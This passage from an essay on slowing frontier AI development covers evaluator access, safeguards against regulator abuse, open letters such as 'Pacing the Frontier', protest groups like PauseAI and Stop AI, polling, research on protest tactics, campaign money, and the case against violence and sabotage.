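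Embedded evaluators could compare a company's reports with what its staff do. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising evaluators access, but says the companies have held some of it back to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also withheld much of the evidence for METR's finding about the company's accelerating progress, citing commercial reasons. A law could require full access and bind evaluators to secrecy, but they would still need a way to report a danger to the government over the company's objection.

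### Who controls the regulator

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down. A government that can block a model before release could use that power to punish a company for criticising the government, or to demand changes to what the model tells people about politics. It could also approve a model for its own military or police while forbidding everyone else to use it. Carlsmith worries that efforts to restrain AI may concentrate power, especially when they bring development in many countries under central control.

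Governments already hold similar powers over other industries. Aviation authorities worldwide grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and few people saw this as a step towards authoritarian rule. But officials rarely gain political influence from deciding which airliners can fly. With AI, they would control a tool they might want to use for surveillance or propaganda, so safeguards against abuse need to be stronger.

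Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei would make the authorities follow a clear procedure before blocking a model. A law could also require them to publish their reasons, allow quick appeals to a court, and separate the people who test models from those who decide what to block. Each of these safeguards protects companies but also gives them a way to delay an urgent order. As a compromise, a law could let an agency block a model immediately for a few weeks but require a court's approval to extend the block.

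Governments may intervene even if no regulator is given these powers. Leicht expects politicians to try to slow AI eventually, as its abilities grow and incidents continue. If nobody has prepared a workable method by then, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or two, banning new models, or summoning chief executives to tell them that recursive self-improvement is now forbidden.

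## Open letters, protest and public opinion

Politicians are more likely to restrain AI developers if voters demand it. People who want AI development to slow down therefore write open letters, protest outside company offices and commission polls. They also pressure the companies, whose managers care about their reputation and depend on researchers who could work elsewhere.

### How public pressure could work

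Elections are the most obvious way to get new laws, but they work only if voters care enough about an issue for it to change their votes. Otherwise, legislators lose little by ignoring public opinion on it.

A bad reputation can also cost a company customers. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against dangerous AI, cites a Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Sales of AI products have still grown quickly.

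Employees have more leverage because they are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

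In 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter about military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that officials could divide the companies only if "none of us know where the others stand". This is the assurance problem in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate too. A letter signed by staff at rival companies provides some of that assurance, although the signatories can't commit their employers to anything.

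Pressure can also change what researchers find acceptable. Few scientists would want colleagues to know they were trying to clone a human, even where it was legal. If training a dangerous model carried the same stigma, developers would struggle to hire. Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she had little evidence. By late 2026 the leaders of the biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, but the delays that followed lasted weeks or months. Persuading leaders is apparently not enough while they still compete.

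### Four letters and what followed

The best-known letters about AI risk differ greatly in what they ask for. The Future of Life Institute organised the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and the third. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, organised the second. Employees of frontier developers signed the fourth.

| Letter | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
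|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 people, including Elon Musk | Developers did not agree to a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and company leaders | Britain held the first AI safety summit that November |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 people, including politicians of left and right | Two members of Congress proposed a permanent ban, which has not passed |
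| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI | 1,324 employees of frontier developers by early August | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but Congress passed no law |

The pause letter made the most precise demand: a public, verifiable pause by all the main developers, and a government moratorium if companies would not agree quickly. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Musk, who backed the letter, set up a competing AI company, xAI, the same month it came out. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, four experts whose work the letter cited voiced concern about it.

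The extinction statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. At the British summit, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement may have contributed to this, but so did the release of GPT-4, which had drawn governments' attention to AI around the world.

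These two letters barely changed how worried Americans were, judging by surveys from mid-April and early June 2023. A person picked at random from the June survey had a 52% chance of being more worried than one picked from the April survey, where 50% would mean no difference. The April survey came after the pause letter, so the comparison misses any effect that letter had in its first weeks.

The superintelligence statement attracted a much broader group. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories in its newsletter, and the total has since more than doubled. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, says the proposal is not a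 ban or moratorium in the usual sense because it only requires adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a pause with no fixed end, since nobody has specified how much scientific agreement or public support would be enough to lift it.

"Pacing the Frontier" came from inside the AI industry. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing down AI development later, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one.

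A plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from launch day shows 1,134 signatories. Almost a quarter were anonymous, which suggests that some employees still expect repercussions for speaking up. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories five days later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a higher rate, and xAI was notably absent.

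Mowshowitz thinks the wording was close to the strongest that so many insiders would accept. It avoided the word "pause", distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, and left the worst dangers vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, called this soft-pedalling. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement with the bridge's benefits to commuters.

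The vague wording also hid disagreement. One signatory at OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development, while another said he did not favour stopping and would fight to keep any pause from lasting forever. Both supported preparing for a slowdown, but they might disagree about whether to start one.

It is hard to tell how much the letter achieved, because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman felt the breach "viscerally" and later said companies might have to slow down so that society could prepare. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), sponsors of three state AI safety laws called such incidents a warning shot and urged the developers to coordinate a slower pace. The incidents probably persuaded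 people that the danger was real, and the employees' letter gave them something specific to ask for.

### Protest groups

The largest protest group, PauseAI, started in the Netherlands in 2023 and now has branches in several countries. It uses only lawful methods, such as demonstrations, leaflets and meetings with politicians. In June 2025 about 60 supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians made the same complaint in an open letter that PauseAI had organised. The demand was narrow, and anyone could check whether the company had kept its promise.

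Stop AI, a smaller American group, uses nonviolent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and accepted arrest. In September 2025 other protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did the same. DeepMind would have to stop only if its competitors also stopped, so the promise addresses the objection that a company can't slow down alone. The protester ended his strike without getting this commitment.

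### What voters want and how much they care

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly, but few choose a candidate for that reason. Survey results depend heavily on what pollsters ask.

| Poll of Americans | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | Concern that AI could end the human race | 37% concerned |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 44% harm, 38% good |
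| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Slow and heavily regulated development | 73% in favour |
| CBS News exit poll, November 2026 | AI data centres as a factor in the vote | A major factor for more than half |
| Post-election polling, November 2026 | What drove the vote | AI 1%, last on the list |

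The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, gave them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, and asked about benefits as well as risks. But people might answer differently if the question about a pause "until proven safe" mentioned drawbacks such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead in AI. The institute also published the results three days before it launched its superintelligence statement.

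Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, then claimed that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% of respondents who favoured fast, unregulated development from 100%, which counts everybody who was undecided or wanted something in between as an opponent. The 64% who would delay superhuman AI until it is safe, or never build it, are better evidence of opposition. Small changes between polls also mean little. For example, the institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters, has a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points.

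The two results from November 2026 can both be true, because voters can have several major reasons for a choice but only one main reason. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes AI data centres as a major factor for over half of voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, on the 1% for whom AI drove the vote. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Living costs were well ahead of AI in a survey reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

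Voters can give AI a low priority in a general election and still oppose data centres in a local ballot, where they don't have to weigh AI against the price of food. According to Mills, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. The same people might not vote to limit the training of AI models.

Buchanan also found that when pollsters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. That gives the new Congress a reason to act, since restrictions would be popular. But legislators who meet lobbyists every week and hear little from voters may still side with the lobbyists. Many people also think powerful AI is coming whether they want it or not, and people who feel resigned are less likely to campaign. In the Future of Life Institute's full survey report (2025), half of Americans expected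 companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

### What experiments on protest have found

Extreme protest usually makes people like the protesters less. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, three of them with methods and predictions registered in advance. Participants were shown accounts of protests for various causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion, that varied in how extreme the protesters' actions were. They supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, and in five of the six experiments they also supported the cause itself less. The effect was largely independent of their earlier views. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral and identified less with the protesters.

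Yet a radical group can increase support for a moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the tactics and aims of another group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

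Evidence from a real campaign supports the same conclusion. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group that took no part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protests, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

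These results are consistent if extreme tactics lower support for the groups that use them but raise it for more moderate groups. This benefit depends on the public knowing a moderate group to compare them with. British people had known Friends of the Earth for decades, whereas most people have probably never heard of PauseAI. A protest that blocks an office door could therefore be the first thing they learn about the movement, and no moderate group would gain support from it.

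Employees and officials are in a different position because they already know the moderate options. An OpenAI researcher may have seen signing "Pacing the Frontier" as cautious compared with a hunger strike, but no experiment has tested this on AI companies' staff. The experiments also measured attitudes, mostly within minutes, whereas protesters who want to change the law need people to act months later.

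### Warnings that attract investors and armies

A warning that AI could destroy the world also implies that AI could be immensely powerful. When the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. That year, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, might have done more than anyone to speed up its development. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference Yudkowsky co-founded.

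Warnings probably influenced investors more when few of them had heard of advanced AI. Today investors can see what the models do and how much revenue they bring in. Anthropic's record share sale shows that years of warnings did not scare buyers away, but it does not show that the warnings attracted them. Alarming people is also a risky way to advertise. At the Newsweek event that Mills describes, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that executives' warnings had reinforced public anxiety about AI. Hinton and Bengio, who have no AI product to sell, gave the same warning as the executives.

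Warnings may backfire more seriously when they reach armed forces. In August 1939 Szilárd, who had tried to keep fission research secret, helped write a letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme. Germany never came close to a bomb, but by the time this was clear, the United States had almost finished its own. An official who hears that superintelligence would be decisive in war may likewise conclude that his country must build it first.

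Campaigners can reduce this risk by describing the AI system itself as the threat, whoever builds it. Einstein's letter was about a rival's weapon, so building one first was a natural response, but it would be a poor response to a machine that nobody could control. Governments worried about national security have sometimes chosen restraint, as when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. But campaigners can't control which part of the message officials remember. In September, after months of warnings, President Trump still spoke of AI as a race to be won, though he might have done so without them.

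### Party politics and campaign money

If one party adopts a cause, the other may start to oppose it. In the CBS exit poll, most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, and several successful Democratic candidates made the issue central to their campaigns. A Republican leader could reasonably see opposition to AI as a threat to his party. Such a partisan split would make a federal law much harder to pass, because neither party is likely to win enough seats to override a veto alone.

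So far voters are less divided than their leaders. Most Republicans in the same poll also opposed a data centre in their area. Prominent people on both sides signed the superintelligence statement. Campaigners can protect this agreement by working with both parties on a narrow demand, but they can't stop candidates from using a popular issue against their opponents.

Pressure for regulation has also provoked spending against it. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future soon targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which could discourage politicians elsewhere from proposing similar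 laws.

Supporters of regulation also raise money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs AI safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign. The industry would probably have spent money on elections even without protests, since it had state laws to fight. Its spending can backfire because it gives candidates a wealthy opponent to run against. Representative Greg Casar has urged fellow Democrats not to let AI money silence them. In local votes on data centres, at least, the industry did not win over the public with its spending.

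### Allies, false alarms and sympathetic staff

People who fear a catastrophe could gain supporters by joining campaigns about jobs, copyright or disinformation, but some of them worry that this would distort their case. The same complaints apply to many useful technologies and would have justified stopping the printing press, so they are a poor way to tell which AI models are dangerous. A coalition worried mainly about jobs might restrict how businesses use AI but leave companies free to train stronger models in private.

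Allies may not want slower development. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and others signed a statement about AI's economic effects. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) summarises their demand as immediate preparation for a very fast transformation. A government could satisfy it with retraining and unemployment benefits. An alliance works best when its members support the same law for different reasons, because each can then argue for it honestly. Campaigners who repeat claims they don't believe weaken the alliance, because opponents will eventually find out.

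False alarms are another danger. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado warnings and casualties across the United States. In areas with more false alarms, later tornadoes killed and injured more people, presumably because residents had stopped taking cover. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. If AI campaigners predict a disaster by a certain year and nothing happens, people may ignore a later warning that is correct.

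However, a quiet period is weak evidence against a warning about a small risk. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10% a year and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The chance of five years without a disaster is 59% if the campaigner is right and 95% if the sceptic is. After five such years, someone who initially thought each equally likely to be right should give the campaigner a 38% chance, which is a real loss of credibility but not a refutation. Campaigners can limit this loss by giving probabilities instead of dates and saying beforehand what would change their minds.

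Finally, public pressure can alienate company employees who agree with much of the criticism. One OpenAI employee called "Pacing the Frontier" the first letter of its kind that he found reasonable, and added that he opposed stopping. He would presumably not have signed a demand for an immediate pause. Employees who feel under attack may also stop talking to critics, who would then learn less about what the companies are doing.

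But more than a thousand employees signed despite years of protest outside their offices. Campaigners can criticise a company's decisions without insulting its staff, and can offer staff something specific to support. Losing some sympathy may also be worthwhile if the pressure produces a law, because a law binds people whether or not they sympathise with the campaign.

### Why campaigners reject violence and sabotage

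PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence. Attacking AI researchers or destroying their equipment would injure or endanger people, including some who are trying to make AI safe. It would also let a few individuals impose their judgement of a disputed danger on everybody else. The person most likely to act would be the one who had overestimated the danger most, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Campaigners who want governments to restrain developers by law also undermine their own case if they break the law by using force.

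Violence would also probably fail. If saboteurs destroyed 5% of a company's compute while its total was growing fivefold a year, the company would make up the loss in about 12 days. It would then have good reason to hide its facilities and share less with outsiders, which would make AI development harder to inspect. Governments might also protect the developers as national assets and treat peaceful critics as suspects.

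Experiments by Feinberg and colleagues suggest that the public would turn against the cause as well. Historical evidence supports this, though it comes from much larger conflicts. Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow governments, end occupations or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Violent campaigns may have faced harsher regimes, which would explain part of the difference.

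Even a threat of violence does damage. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a report that a former member of Stop AI might want to hurt them. Stop AI said he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. The group had acted responsibly, but OpenAI's employees now had a reason to fear the protesters outside.
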